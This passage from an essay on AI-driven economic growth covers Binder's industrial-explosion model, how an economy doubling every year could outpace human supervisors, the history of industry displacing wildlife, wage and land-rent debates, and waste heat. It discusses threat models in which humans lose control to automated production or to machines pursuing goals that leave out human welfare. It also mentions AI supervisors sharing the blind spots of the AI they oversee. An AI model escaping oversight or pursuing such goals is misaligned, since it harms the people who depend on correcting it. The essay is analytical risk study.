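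These two corrections raise the estimate to between one and two years. Davidson and Hadshar then suggest halving it, because perhaps half the cost of a robot today is for human mental work that AI could do very cheaply. That again gives about a year or less, though they trust this estimate less than the one based on factories.

The note gives a few reasons why real robots might multiply towards the faster end of this range. People would help at first, and companies could convert existing factories instead of building new ones. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all had periods of doubling about every two years. The note is inconsistent about the initial doubling time, which it puts on the order of a year in the main text but at "a few years" at the end of the appendix. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double.

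The estimate based on factories also leaves out the cost of replacing worn-out machines and the cost of the expensive equipment that other industries need to supply factories with ore, electricity and transport.

### Binder's model of the whole economy

Binder includes both costs in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He uses input-output tables, in which the US government records what each industry buys from every other. One entry, for example, is the amount that aluminium smelters spend on electricity. The latest detailed tables describe 2017 and cover 402 industries, and his model uses 398 of them. He adds data on how much equipment each industry has and how quickly it wears out.

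The method is easiest to follow in an imaginary economy with one industry, whose product can serve as either a material or a machine. Each unit of yearly output uses up 0.4 units in materials and replacements for worn-out machines. That leaves 0.6 units to invest. Producing one more unit a year requires 0.9 units of machines. If the economy reinvests everything, its growth rate is:

(1 − 0.4) / 0.9 = 0.67 per year

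New machines immediately help make more machines, so growth compounds continuously. The doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by the growth rate, or 0.693/0.67, which is about 1.04 years. If each unit of output needed twice as many machines, or if people consumed half of the 0.6 units, the growth rate would halve and the economy would take just over two years to double.

With many industries, the calculation becomes a matrix equation:

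(I − A − D)x = gBx

Here x lists how much each industry produces, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged. A gives the materials each industry uses, D the capital it has to replace and B the capital it needs. Binder looks for the highest growth rate, g, at which all industries can expand together without any running short. In the 1930s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find this rate.

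The table below converts Binder's growth rates into doubling times, in years. Each row adds a complication to the rows above it.

| What the model includes | Equipment used as much as now | Plants staffed around the clock |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| The cost of robots and computing | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| More expensive mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 1.5 | 1.2 |
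| People consuming part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

The commonly quoted figure of one doubling a year therefore applies to an economy that reinvests all its output. If people receive a share of the output, the growth rate roughly halves, although Binder expects competition between countries and companies to keep reinvestment high. A simpler version of the model, with free labour, gives doubling times of 1.0 to 1.8 years for 16 rich countries, with Germany the slowest. Binder excludes Britain and Ireland because of problems with their data.

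Binder's result is more sensitive to the price of machine labour than he suggests. In his August article, he wrote that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not significantly affect growth. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, making both robots and computing ten times as expensive lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.1 years if equipment is used as much as it is now. Growth would still be very fast, but a tenfold error is quite possible, because Binder's figure for the computing needed to replace a worker comes from an estimate for the human brain whose plausible range spans a factor of 10,000.

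Binder's results are similar to Davidson and Hadshar's, but the two don't independently confirm each other. Both use US government data on physical capital. Davidson and Hadshar's estimate based on factories was partly Binder's idea, and Davidson commented on Binder's work.

### Getting there from today's economy

The United States could not start growing at this rate at once, because it would first have to change what it produces. Machinery is about 1% of output now, but would be 17% in Binder's fastest-growing economy. Construction would rise from about 5% to nearly 20%.

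Binder models the change separately, using 71 broader industries and assuming AGI arrived today. In the model, investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, so physical goods would become more expensive at first. Factories might even hire more people during the boom. The number of robots would go from almost none to tens of millions within a few years. Electricity generation would grow more slowly, doubling in about four years and again in another two, because it is already a large industry and power plants require a lot of capital.

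These forecasts also depend on how much people save and how long construction takes. If people saved 30% of output and new equipment and buildings took a year to come into use, electricity generation would take almost seven years to double for the first time.

The early years matter a great deal for human control. Electricity use and robot production would be rising fast enough for anyone to notice, and expanding the machine economy would still require human workers, who could refuse to do the work.

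### What could slow it down?

Construction delays slow growth less than one might expect. Most factories take one to two years to build, though Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days. Because builders use their materials gradually, Binder counts the average delay as half the construction time. Even if the average delay were two years for buildings and six months for equipment, the fully automated economy he models would double in about a year and a half.

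However, his model uses one average delay for all buildings and one for all equipment, so it can miss a bottleneck in a single product. If ASML needed five years to double its production of advanced chipmaking machines, factories for the newest chips would have to wait for them, even if the buildings were finished sooner. Machines could use older chips, but the same problem could arise with transformers or any other product that few companies know how to make.

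Some tasks may also be hard to automate. Binder answers that if people still had to do one task in 20, everyone who had lost other work could move to the remaining tasks. Output could then grow twentyfold, or a little over four doublings, before workers ran short. He thinks someone would probably have automated the remaining tasks by then.

This assumes that nearly everyone can do the remaining work. If only a tenth of the displaced workers could do it, the share of the workforce doing the remaining tasks would rise from 5% to 14.5%, and output could grow only about threefold. An accountant might learn to unload parts with an AI adviser's help, but learning to repair a high-voltage line is harder.

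Economists who study these remaining tasks can reach very different forecasts. In a preliminary paper, Jones and Tonetti find that automation speeds up growth, but that output is only 4% higher in 2040, and 19% higher in 2060, than it would have been without the acceleration. They call the tasks people still do "weak links". Cheaper bricks, for example, don't help much if a house has to wait for an electrician. They estimate that machines have historically taken over about 2% of the remaining tasks each year. If that pace continued, people would still be doing half of today's tasks after 34 years. They relied on ChatGPT to estimate this rate, and warn that their numbers are likely to change.

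Jones and Tonetti's forecast is compatible with Binder's calculation, because they model an economy that automates its tasks gradually, whereas he starts with one in which machines can already do everything. The economists Trammell and Korinek also conclude that fully automating production, so that machines can replicate themselves, would dramatically raise growth. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether and when full automation will happen.

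Konrad Kording and a co-author divide the economy into an intelligence sector and a physical sector. According to a summary by the podcast Justified Posteriors, output in their model levels off no matter how much AI improves. This is a good argument against expecting explosive growth from software alone, but it applies to Binder's economy only if robots can't expand the physical sector.

How much regulation slowed growth would depend on what it restricted. Longer waits for factory permits would act like construction delays, and in the model growth stays rapid even when those are long. A limit on how much electricity generation a country may add each year would have a much larger effect, since all the other industries need power. Forethought's summary of Fin Moorhouse's podcast interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), gives the result as roughly annual doubling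 even under "heavy regulation". The 2017 tables include what American companies spent on following the rules of the time, but they can't include the effect of a government refusing to allow new factories. Binder doubts that every government would refuse.

Another common objection is that nobody would want so many goods. Binder calculates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. That is a little over three doublings, so consumer demand could sustain growth for some years, and governments might go on ordering weapons after that. Human demand would eventually limit an economy that existed to serve people, but not Critch's production web, in which automated companies buy from one another. The objection is therefore weakest against the kind of economy that people have most reason to fear.

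When Vasco Grilo reposted the podcast interview on a discussion forum, he commented that he thought the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is. This seems right, and Binder partly concedes it. In *The AI Industrial Explosion* he accepts that economists who predict slow growth may be right, but only if full automation doesn't happen. Binder has made a good case that ordinary shortages of steel, copper or building time would not hold a fully automated economy to today's growth rate, but his figures can't show that anyone will build one.

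### Supervising an economy that doubles every year

Suppose 1,000 people supervise a country's automated factories and can give each factory an hour of attention a week. After five yearly doublings, there are 32 times as many factories, and the same 1,000 people can give each one less than two minutes. Giving each factory an hour a week would take 32,000 supervisors. If each supervisor needed four years of training, colleges would always have to train enough people for an economy 16 times its current size.

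Slower growth would make supervision much easier. If the economy doubled every two years, the supervisors' work would take ten years to grow 32-fold. At the pace Jones and Tonetti forecast, ordinary recruitment could probably keep up.

The work might also grow more slowly than the number of factories. If all 32 factories were identical, engineers could review the design once and then check only for differences between the copies. This would fit Binder's model, in which technology never changes. But he expects new technology to transform production within a few doublings, so many of the factories would probably have new designs. And if the factories were identical, any mistake the engineers missed in the design would be in all of them.

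Supervisors would also lack the decades of experience that airlines had with similar aircraft. When an economy doubles every year, about half of its factories are less than a year old. A fault that takes three years to appear would show up first in the oldest factories, and by then there would be eight times as many factories as when those were built.

AI could do much of the supervising, since it can multiply as fast as the factories. Binder expects AI minds to vastly outnumber human ones within a few doublings. People would then have to judge whether the AI supervisors were doing their job. Supervisors built on the same model as the AI running the factories might also share its blind spots, as Anthropic's AI boss did.

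Governments would find it harder to respond in time. If the economy doubled every year and a parliament took two years to pass a law on automated factories, the economy would be four times as large when the law took effect, and about three-quarters of the factories would have been built since the debate began.

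## What did human industrial expansion do to other species?

Human industry has already gone through one long period of rapid growth, and other animals had no say in it. People displaced some species without noticing and hunted others on purpose. They bred a few species in enormous numbers, including horses, but bred far fewer horses once engines took over their work. Researchers who worry about advanced AI often mention this history, usually in a sentence or two.

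### What causes the losses?

In 2019 the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), through which governments assess the state of nature, ranked five direct causes of its decline. Changes in how people use land and sea, such as turning forest into farmland, came first. Direct exploitation, which includes hunting, fishing and logging, came second, followed by climate change, pollution and invasive species.

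*The direct drivers of recent global anthropogenic biodiversity loss* (2022) combined the results of many studies comparing these causes. It has the same top two but puts pollution third. Climate change came only fourth on land, which the Natural History Museum's *Destruction of forests and grasslands is biggest cause of biodiversity loss* calls perhaps the most surprising result. In the oceans, exploitation and climate change do the most damage.

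Bellard, Marino and Courchamp (2022), in *Ranking threats to biodiversity and why it doesn’t matter*, argue that such lists are of little use for conservation and may mislead governments. *Ecotoxicology in the Context of Biodiversity Loss* adds that researchers probably underestimate pollution, because the combined effect of many chemicals is hard to measure. Neither criticism gives much reason to doubt that land use and exploitation have mattered most so far.

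### What the world's mammals weigh

Biologists have documented more than 900 extinctions since 1500, but a species can lose nearly all its members without going extinct. Lior Greenspoon and colleagues at the Weizmann Institute in Israel therefore estimate biomass, the total weight of the living animals in a group.

*The global biomass of wild mammals* (2023) estimates that all wild land mammals together weigh about 20 million tonnes, with a range of 13 to 38 million. That is roughly 3 kilograms for each person on Earth. Wild mammals in the sea weigh about 40 million tonnes, with a range of 20 to 80 million. Wild mammals on land and in the sea make up 5% of the weight of all mammals, according to Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025). People make up 36%, and livestock and pets 59%. The world's dogs alone weigh about as much as all the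 wild mammals on land.

A second study by the group, from 2025, goes back to 1850. The table combines the Weizmann Institute's totals with Our World in Data's land figures. The 1850 figure for the sea is the total minus the land figure.

| Mammals | 1850 (million tonnes) | Now (million tonnes) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wild, on land | 50 | 20 |
| Wild, in the sea | 150 | 40 |
| People and domesticated animals | 200 | about 1,100 |

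The combined weight of wild mammals has fallen by about 70% since 1850, and their share of total mammal weight has fallen from half to a twentieth. The estimates for 1850 are very uncertain, and Nature Asia's *Human movement surpasses that of all land animals* (2025) reports only that the weight of wild mammals has "more than halved". If the table is roughly right, nearly four-fifths of the loss was at sea.

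On land, much of the damage came before industry. Wild land mammals weighed about 120 million tonnes in total 100,000 years ago, 90 million 10,000 years ago and 50 million in 1850. Hunters and farmers without engines caused at least part of that loss. The total then fell to 20 million tonnes in about 170 years, after taking nearly 10,000 years to fall from 90 million to 50 million.

Humans and their livestock also gained more mass than wild mammals lost. The total mass of all mammals is several times what it was in 1850, because fertiliser, fossil fuels and better crops let farmers feed far more animals from the same land.

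Other researchers have challenged the 2023 estimate, using local counts of how many animals live in a given area to put the weight of just 158 land species at 55 million tonnes. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Reply to Santini et al*, answer that ten species account for about 85% of that weight, and that the method gives far higher populations than specialists accept. Even if wild land mammals did weigh 55 million tonnes, wild mammals would make up only about 8% of the total weight of all mammals.

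### Orangutans in Borneo

Companies have cleared much of Borneo's rainforest for timber and palm oil, so its orangutans seem to be a clear case of animals that lost their habitat. *Global demand for natural resources eliminated more than 100,000 Bornean orangutans* (Voigt, Wich and colleagues, 2018) combined field surveys with satellite data to estimate that more than 100,000 disappeared between 1999 and 2015. Logging, deforestation or plantations affected half of the population.

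Orangutan numbers fell fastest where people had cleared the land. But most orangutans lived elsewhere, and land clearance explains only a small part of the total loss. Many more vanished from standing forest, including forest that nobody had logged. Something besides the loss of trees must have killed them, and earlier studies had found that hunting was a major cause. Serge Wich, one of the researchers, says in The Leakey Foundation's *In 16 years Borneo lost more than 100,000 orangutans* that the animals can survive to some extent in a mixture of forest and plantations, but only if people don't kill them.

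The two causes are hard to separate. Logging roads help hunters reach the animals, and an orangutan whose forest has become a plantation may eat the crop, which gives the farmer a reason to shoot it.

In Kenya's rangelands, livestock may simply have displaced wildlife. Between 1977 and 2016, the number of sheep and goats there rose by 76%, while 18 common wild species declined by an average of 68%, according to *Extreme Wildlife Declines and Concurrent Increase in Livestock Numbers in Kenya*. But the timing doesn't prove that sheep and goats caused the decline, and the number of cattle fell by a quarter over the same period.

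### Industrial whaling

Whalers killed whales deliberately, but until the late nineteenth century they hunted from sailing ships and rowing boats and could not catch the fastest species. Engines and exploding harpoons let them hunt every kind of whale. Kerosene had by then replaced whale oil in lamps, which might have saved the whales, but demand rose again after chemists learned to harden whale oil for margarine and soap.

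*Emptying the oceans* (Rocha, Clapham and Ivashchenko, 2014) estimates that the whaling industry killed 2.9 million whales between 1900 and 1999, more than 2 million of them in the Southern Hemisphere, as Scientific American reports. By mid-1962, ships with modern equipment had killed as many sperm whales as whalers took in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined. The industry also killed 379,000 blue whales, and about 10,000 remain, according to Boston Magazine's *New Bedford Scientist*.

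Governments knew that whales were becoming scarce, and in 1946 they agreed to regulate whaling. Their agreement created the International Whaling Commission, which collected catch figures and set limits. The limits were too high, and some of the figures were false. The Soviet Union killed 534,204 whales and left a third of them out of its reports. It reported taking 11 North Pacific right whales but had taken 762, according to NOAA Fisheries, the US agency for marine life. In 2012 the agency's scientists estimated that only about 30 of these whales were left in the eastern North Pacific.

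The commission's ban on commercial whaling took effect in 1986. The decline then slowed and some populations partly recovered, although many are still far smaller than they were, as Daily Maverick (2025) reports. Humpback whales off Brazil have made one of the best recoveries. Biologists estimate that their population fell to about 450 in the 1950s and has since grown to about 25,000, close to its size before whaling.

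The ban on commercial whaling did little economic harm to most countries, because by 1986 vegetable oils and petroleum products had replaced what they once got from whales. Norway and Japan still had whaling industries, and both objected to the ban.

### Working horses

American farmers did not want to get rid of their horses, and they had long depended on them. The number of horses on US farms peaked at about 21.4 million in 1915, according to The Twentieth Century's *1938* (2013). Mules did much of the work in the South. In *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, a report for the US Department of Agriculture, Csorba (1959) counts almost 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and fewer than 3.4 million in 1958. Cowboy Way's *Horse and Mule Population In The USA* gives just over 3 million for 1960.

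American farms had about 246,000 tractors in 1920, or one for every hundred horses and mules. By 1954 they had 4.69 million tractors, more than the number of horses and mules, according to census figures reported by Southeast AgNet (2026).

Tractors worked faster than horses and mules. In a 1943 study from the South, farmers who used a tractor instead of mules for certain jobs cut their operating costs per acre by up to half. Horses also had to be fed on days they didn't work, and those days became more common. By 1956, about two-thirds of the farms that still worked horses or mules did so on fewer than ten days a year. The animals lasted longest on small cotton and tobacco farms, where labour was cheap and the land couldn't earn enough to cover the cost of a tractor.

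As demand for horses fell, so did their price. The average farm horse was worth about $106 in the years before the First World War and $84 at the start of 1939, even though most other things had become more expensive. Raising a foal was no longer profitable, because it could not do heavy work until it was about three years old, and by then the farmer might own a tractor. Many horses probably finished their working lives and were not replaced.

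Others were slaughtered for animal food, mostly for dogs and cats. Between 1948 and 1958, the number killed for this purpose averaged about 40% of the net fall in the farm horse population, according to Csorba. The share of all dying horses that became pet food was lower, because births offset some deaths. In 1952, the worst year, the plants processed 357,000 animals while the population fell by 886,000.

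Cowboy Way reports about 10 million horses in the United States today. The older figures cover only farms, so the recovery is smaller than it looks, but many people now keep horses because they enjoy riding them.

### Did anyone mean any harm?

Hardly anyone who took part in industrial expansion wanted animals to suffer or die out. Farmers wanted land for crops and pasture, and livestock production now occupies more than a quarter of the world's land surface, according to *Livestock–wildlife interactions*. Builders wanted sand, stone and metal, and by 2020 the roads, buildings, machines and other things people had made weighed more than all living things on Earth, as *Homo sapiens, industrialisation and the environmental mismatch hypothesis* notes. Orangutans live on forest fruit, so they find little food in a palm oil plantation, even if its owner means them no harm.

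Much of the damage, though, was deliberate. Land use has done the most harm across all kinds of species, but most of the wild mammal biomass lost since 1850 was in the sea, where people deliberately killed whales for more than a century. Whalers acted for money, not out of hostility, and a live whale was worth something to them only if they expected to catch it later.

People often learned the size of the losses only afterwards. Estimates of the total weight of wild mammals go back only a few decades, so the figures for 1850 are reconstructions. Voigt and colleagues published their results three years after the period in which the orangutans disappeared. Better measurement might have helped the orangutans, but whale numbers kept falling even though officials collected catch reports every year.

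### Animals that did well

Cattle are more abundant by weight than any wild mammal. They account for 38% of the weight of all mammals, slightly more than people do. Poultry weigh about 30 million tonnes, probably more than twice as much as all wild birds, though estimates for wild birds range from 5 to 24 million tonnes. These animals multiplied because people wanted to eat them, and farmers gave them food, shelter and protection from predators.

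Some wild animals have done well without anyone wanting them. Rats and pigeons live on what people drop, and foxes and raccoons raid bins in many cities. White-tailed deer have a greater total weight than almost any other species of wild land mammal. Hunters had reduced them to fewer than a million in the United States by about 1900. There are now around 30 million, because laws limited hunting and because farms and suburban gardens suit deer better than deep forest does.

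Law has also helped less adaptable species. In the Caatinga, a dry forest region in Brazil, the weight of larger mammals at 73 sites has fallen by an average of 77% from its historical level, and big species have suffered most. The sites with the most mammals left are in protected areas, according to *Reconstructing the degree of mammal defaunation throughout the Caatinga*. Some of these areas may have been protected because they still had wildlife, so protection may not fully explain why more mammals remain there.

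Mountain gorillas in the Virunga mountains of central Africa depend directly on human protection. Armed rangers guard them, vets treat their injuries, and tourists pay a great deal to spend an hour near them. About 250 were left in the early 1980s, and a later survey counted just over 600.

### What are large numbers worth to livestock?

Chickens are numerous because people find them useful, and their numbers are almost no guide to how they live. Most chickens raised for meat go to slaughter at about six weeks old, although a chicken can live for several years. Breeders have selected them to grow so fast that many have trouble walking. In many countries, sows spend much of their pregnancy in crates too narrow to turn round in.

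The English writer Leslie Stephen argued in 1896 that the pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon, because without it there would be hardly any pigs. The animal welfare campaigner Henry Salt replied that an animal that never exists doesn't miss anything. On his view, a farmer does a pig no favour by breeding it and can't claim that its existence makes up for what happens to it later.

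Even someone who accepts Stephen's premise has to ask whether the animal's life is worth living. It may well be for a sheep that grazes on a hillside for several years, but that is much harder to believe of a hen in a small cage. Life in the wild isn't a very high standard, since most wild animals die young from hunger, disease or predators.

Domesticated animals also stay numerous only as long as demand for them lasts. People had used horses for thousands of years, yet American farms got rid of nearly nine-tenths of theirs in four decades. Cattle numbers could fall in the same way if factories could make good beef and milk more cheaply without the animals.

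### The gorilla problem

Stuart Russell, who later wrote *TASRA* with Critch, gave the comparison its best-known form in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). Gorillas and humans share ancestors who lived about ten million years ago. Humans became more intelligent, and the future of the gorillas now depends on what humans decide. Russell asks why people should expect to be better off than gorillas if they create machines much more intelligent than themselves. According to the You On AI Field Guide's *Stuart Russell*, he sees a danger that a capable machine could do harm without malice, by pursuing a goal that leaves out human welfare.

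Russell blames the usual way of designing AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective. He doesn't conclude that people are doomed or should stop working on AI. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, he proposes machines that are uncertain what people really want. Such a machine has a reason to ask them and to let them correct it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that the fate of humanity would depend on a superintelligent machine, as the fate of gorillas depends on humans. He added that humans have one advantage in that they get to build the machine.

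The economist Edoardo Campanella (2024) argues that the arrival of an intelligence that could marginalise people is as plausible as human evolution itself, because evolution has already produced one species that dominates its relatives. That precedent is a reason to think such an intelligence is possible, but a single case can't show how likely it is.

In the documentary *iHuman* (2019), OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever made the comparison that most closely matches the history of land use. He said that people don't hate animals, and many are fond of them, but nobody asks the animals before building a highway between two cities. He expected autonomous AI to treat people in a similar way by default, and concluded that programming such systems correctly would be very important. Samuel Butler's kinder comparison, with horses and dogs, dates from a time when horses still did most of the work on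 farms, and he assumed that machines would continue to need people as servants.

In 1850, wild mammals together weighed more than three times what they weigh today. People were about as intelligent then as they are now. The main changes since then have been in how many people there are, how much energy they use and what their machines can do. Russell, Bostrom and Campanella all start from the difference in intelligence between humans and gorillas, but that difference alone does not explain the decline.

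## Could machine industry displace people in the same way?

Unlike orangutans and whales, people design the machines, own property, make laws and can organise to defend their interests. Whether the comparison with other species holds depends on how many of these advantages would last if industry and armies no longer needed people.

### What orangutans couldn't do

Orangutans had no say in what loggers wanted, whereas engineers can choose a machine's goals, test it and rebuild it if it misbehaves. They can do this even if no one needs human workers. But they have to get the design right, or notice mistakes while they can still correct them. They will have less influence once machines do most of the designing.

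Property gives people a claim on what machines produce. A farm horse got nothing from the tractor that replaced it, but a ploughman with shares in the tractor company might have ended up richer. Owners don't have to be useful to keep that claim. A retired teacher can live on dividends from companies she has never worked for, as long as courts and police enforce her property rights.

Law can also protect those who produce nothing, including small children, people too ill to work, and even some whales and gorillas. But they all depend on others to make and enforce the law. If a small group controlled a police force of machines, everyone else's rights would depend on that group's goodwill.

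Organising depends most on workers being needed, because a strike doesn't stop production if machines can do the strikers' work. Voting would still give people influence as long as elections decided who governed.

People could therefore stay safe long after industry stopped needing them, but they would rely on rules they might no longer be able to enforce themselves.

### Why people might still find work

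Economists disagree about whether people would still earn a living. The optimists start from comparative advantage, a principle David Ricardo used in the early nineteenth century to explain why countries trade. It implies that people can find work even if machines are better at everything.

| Worker | Boards per hour | Chairs per hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robot | 100 | 10 |
| Person | 1 | 1 |

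In an hour, a robot can make either 10 chairs or 100 boards, so its owner gives up 10 boards for each chair it makes. A person can make either one chair or one board in an hour. If the owner trades the person 5 boards for each chair, the owner gives up half as many boards per chair, and the person gets 5 boards for an hour's work instead of one.

This works only while robots are scarce enough that making chairs would keep them from more valuable work. The economics writer Noah Smith argues in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that AI will stay scarce because computing power will always be limited. In his example, a certain amount of computing produces $1,000 of value as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. It therefore makes sense to use the computing for engineering and let the human see the patient. Smith argues that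 more computing wouldn't change this, because it would make society richer and raise the value of AI's best uses.

Pascual Restrepo reaches a similar result with a mathematical model in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He is an economist at Yale University and sits on an economic advisory council for Anthropic. He assumes that computers can do any job given enough computing power, and that this power keeps growing. A worker's pay is then limited by the cost of the computing that could replace her. If that computing costs $40,000 a year, no employer will pay her more. In jobs that computers also do, competition keeps her pay from falling below that amount. Some jobs, perhaps in hospitality or crafts, may pay less than the computing would cost and stay with people, because the computing is worth more elsewhere.

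In the model, total wages never fall below their level before AGI. Restrepo explains this by imagining that some workers move to a zone without AGI and produce what they did before. If their wages outside the zone had fallen below the value of that output, moving them would make the whole economy richer, so a competitive economy would already have moved them. Workers' share of total income still shrinks towards zero, because computing grows faster than the population.

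### Outbid for a field

Restrepo's imaginary zone would need fields, water and electricity. He accepts that his argument about wages fails if the zone has to compete with the rest of the economy for these resources.

If a board sells for $2, the chair maker earns $10 an hour, or $20,000 for a year of 2,000 hours. Suppose her food takes a fifth of a hectare of land, which is about the world's cropland per person, and a farmer rents that land for $100 a year. She can easily afford to eat. But if someone would pay $50,000 a year to cover the plot with solar panels and computers, the farmer has to match that rent, and the chair maker's food costs more than twice her wages. She still has a comparative advantage in chairs, and robot owners still buy them from her, but she can't live on what they pay. A reader made the same objection in the comments on *AGI will not make labor worthless*.

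Matthew Barnett puts the argument into a formula in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, published in January 2025:

Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ

Y is total output, A is the level of technology, L is the number of workers (including machines that can replace people), K is equipment and buildings, and W is land. The exponents a, b and c add up to 1. The wage equals the extra output from one more worker. If L and K both grow a thousandfold while land stays the same, the wage is multiplied by 1,000⁻ᶜ.

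If c is 0.1, wages halve, and technology would have to double output to make up for the loss. If c is 0.3, wages fall by 87%, and technology would have to raise output about eightfold. The result therefore depends heavily on how much production relies on land or other inputs that investment can't expand. The formula also measures wages against the price of goods in general, so a wage could look adequate even if food had become unaffordable.

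Before the Industrial Revolution, growing populations repeatedly pushed wages down to subsistence level. Wages could not stay below it, because people starved and the remaining workers became more valuable. But if machines can do the same work using less energy than a person needs, people could starve without making the remaining workers more valuable. Barnett expects better technology to hold wages up for many years after AGI, then run into physical limits. He guesses there is about a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence by 2045, and a two in three chance by 2125.

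Restrepo thinks the danger is limited, partly because AGI would also help expand the supply of land and energy. In a reply titled *Discussion*, the economists Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) call the benefits to workers "much less assured". They point out that scarce materials such as rare earth minerals might still limit growth. They also object to his starting point, an economy with no automation. Today's workers already share their jobs with machines, and wages have tended to fall when automation took over the most expert parts of a job.

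Smith is optimistic about jobs but shares part of Barnett's worry. He writes that the real economic danger is AI taking so much land and energy that people don't have enough. Markets have done something like this with the Colorado River, where agribusiness uses most of the water and nearby households sometimes run short. But Smith thinks chip factories may limit AI before energy does, since the cost of building one has doubled about every four years. That protection would weaken if robots learned to build the factories cheaply.

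Comparative advantage is a good answer to the claim that people would have nothing useful to do, but it doesn't show how much they would earn. That depends on whether technology improves faster than land and energy become scarce, which nobody can reliably forecast.

### Who would collect the rent?

If the chair maker owned the plot, she could rent it to the computer company for $50,000 and buy food from somewhere cheaper. Restrepo uses this point to defend his conclusion. Even if land stayed scarce, he argues, the combined income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise, and people own all of these.

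But they own very unequal amounts. According to Philip Trammell in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42% had no shares in 2022. Many others have most of their wealth in a house, which would gain little from automation because it contributes nothing to making robots or computers. Even the land under it may not be worth much, since the price of a typical American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Trammell expects that, unless governments redistribute wealth, nearly everything will end up belonging to the people who are richest when full automation arrives, or to those of their heirs who save and invest the most.

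All of these forecasts assume that people can keep what they own. In the February 2026 post *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, Kulveit objects that economists often change a few numbers for the world after AGI and leave the basic structure of society as it is.

Guive Assadi argues in AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026) that giving AI systems property rights would make a violent robot revolution less likely. Assadi works for Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers, so he has an interest in the industry's growth. Even if he is right about violence, AI systems with money could bid for the chair maker's field. Some of the income that Restrepo assigns to the human owners of computers would go to the AI systems instead.

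### Seven doublings of heat

Machine industry could also harm people physically, and heat is the easiest harm to calculate. Nearly all the energy from fuel ends up as heat. The world uses about 620 exajoules of energy a year, an average of about 20 trillion watts. Earth's surface covers about 510 trillion square metres, so the heat averages about 0.04 watts per square metre.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated in 2021 that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would have a warming effect of about 3.9 watts per square metre. The table shows how quickly waste heat would reach that level if all the energy came from fuel.

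| Doublings of energy use | Terawatts | Watts per square metre | Compared with doubled carbon dioxide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20 | 0.04 | 1% |
| 3 | 160 | 0.3 | 8% |
| 5 | 640 | 1.3 | 32% |
| 7 | 2,560 | 5.0 | 128% |

The panel's best estimate is that doubled carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by about 3°C. On that basis, waste heat after seven doublings would add nearly 4°C, although the oceans would delay much of that warming for decades. An eighth doubling would double the heating.

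Seven doublings of energy use would take about 245 years at 2% growth a year, but only 14 years if energy use doubled every two years. An economy can grow faster than its energy use by becoming more efficient, so seven doublings of output might need fewer doublings of energy use.

The calculation doesn't apply to an economy that runs on coal and gas, because carbon dioxide would cause problems long before waste heat did. Burning fossil fuels at 128 times today's rate would release more carbon dioxide in one year than the atmosphere now contains. Binder expects climate damage to limit the use of coal and gas before they run out. He calculates that an economy using solar panels, batteries and nuclear power instead would take closer to two years than one to double. The table fits nuclear power best, including fusion, because its heat comes from energy that would otherwise have stayed in atoms.

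Solar power is different because the sunlight would arrive anyway, and the ground already turns the light it absorbs into heat. A solar panel turns some of the light into electricity, which becomes heat wherever a machine uses it. The only extra heat comes from light that the panel absorbs but the ground would have reflected. Farmland reflects roughly 20% of sunlight, pale desert about 35% and a panel perhaps 10%.

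A nuclear plant turns about a third of its heat into electricity, so 2,560 terawatts of nuclear heat would supply about 850 terawatts of electricity. Solar panels on farmland would add about an eighth as much heat as the nuclear plants while supplying the same electricity. On pale desert they would add about a third as much, because the sand they cover would have reflected more sunlight than farmland does.

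But solar panels need a lot of space. A square metre in a sunny place receives about 200 watts of sunlight, averaged over day and night, and a good panel turns a quarter of that into electricity. Supplying 850 terawatts would therefore take about 17 million square kilometres of panels, nearly twice the area of the Sahara and slightly more than all the land now used for crops. Solar power would replace much of the heat problem with the chair maker's problem. Machine owners might put panels in deserts or at sea instead of on farmland if the law required it or if farmland cost more.

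### Machines that don't need clean air

In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Andrew Critch writes that people might die out from pollution, resource depletion or armed conflict. He doesn't calculate how much of any of these would cause extinction.

Pollution might go unchecked because farming and environmental stewardship both belong to what he calls the human economy. If the human economy shrank while the machine economy grew, fewer companies would lose money when a river became poisonous. Resources could also run out without being polluted. In his production web story, the companies use up farmland and drinking water.

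Some of the heat and pollution would harm machines too, as Ajeya Cotra notes in Planned Obsolescence. Dust makes solar panels less productive, and hot air makes computers harder to cool. Machines might therefore have a reason to limit the damage, but only as far as their own operation required. A chip factory already filters its air far more thoroughly than people need, so it could keep running where nobody could farm.

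War could kill people even if every machine obeyed its owner. Binder notes that in an economy that doubles every year, a country with a two-year head start has four times its rival's production. It can turn much of that production into weapons. A rival that saw this coming might attack early. Such a war could be terrible, but killing every person on Earth would be much harder than defeating a country.

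### Poverty, powerlessness and extinction

"Displacement" could mean that people become poor, lose political power or die out, and arguments for one of these often don't support the others.

Mass poverty would occur only if machines did nearly all valuable work and land or energy became scarce faster than technology could compensate. Most people would also have to own very little, and governments would have to let them go hungry. This last condition is hard to meet in a working democracy, because hungry voters would greatly outnumber AI's owners. Smith expects most governments to tax those owners or restrict AI's energy use before people starve, which is reasonable if governments still answer to voters.

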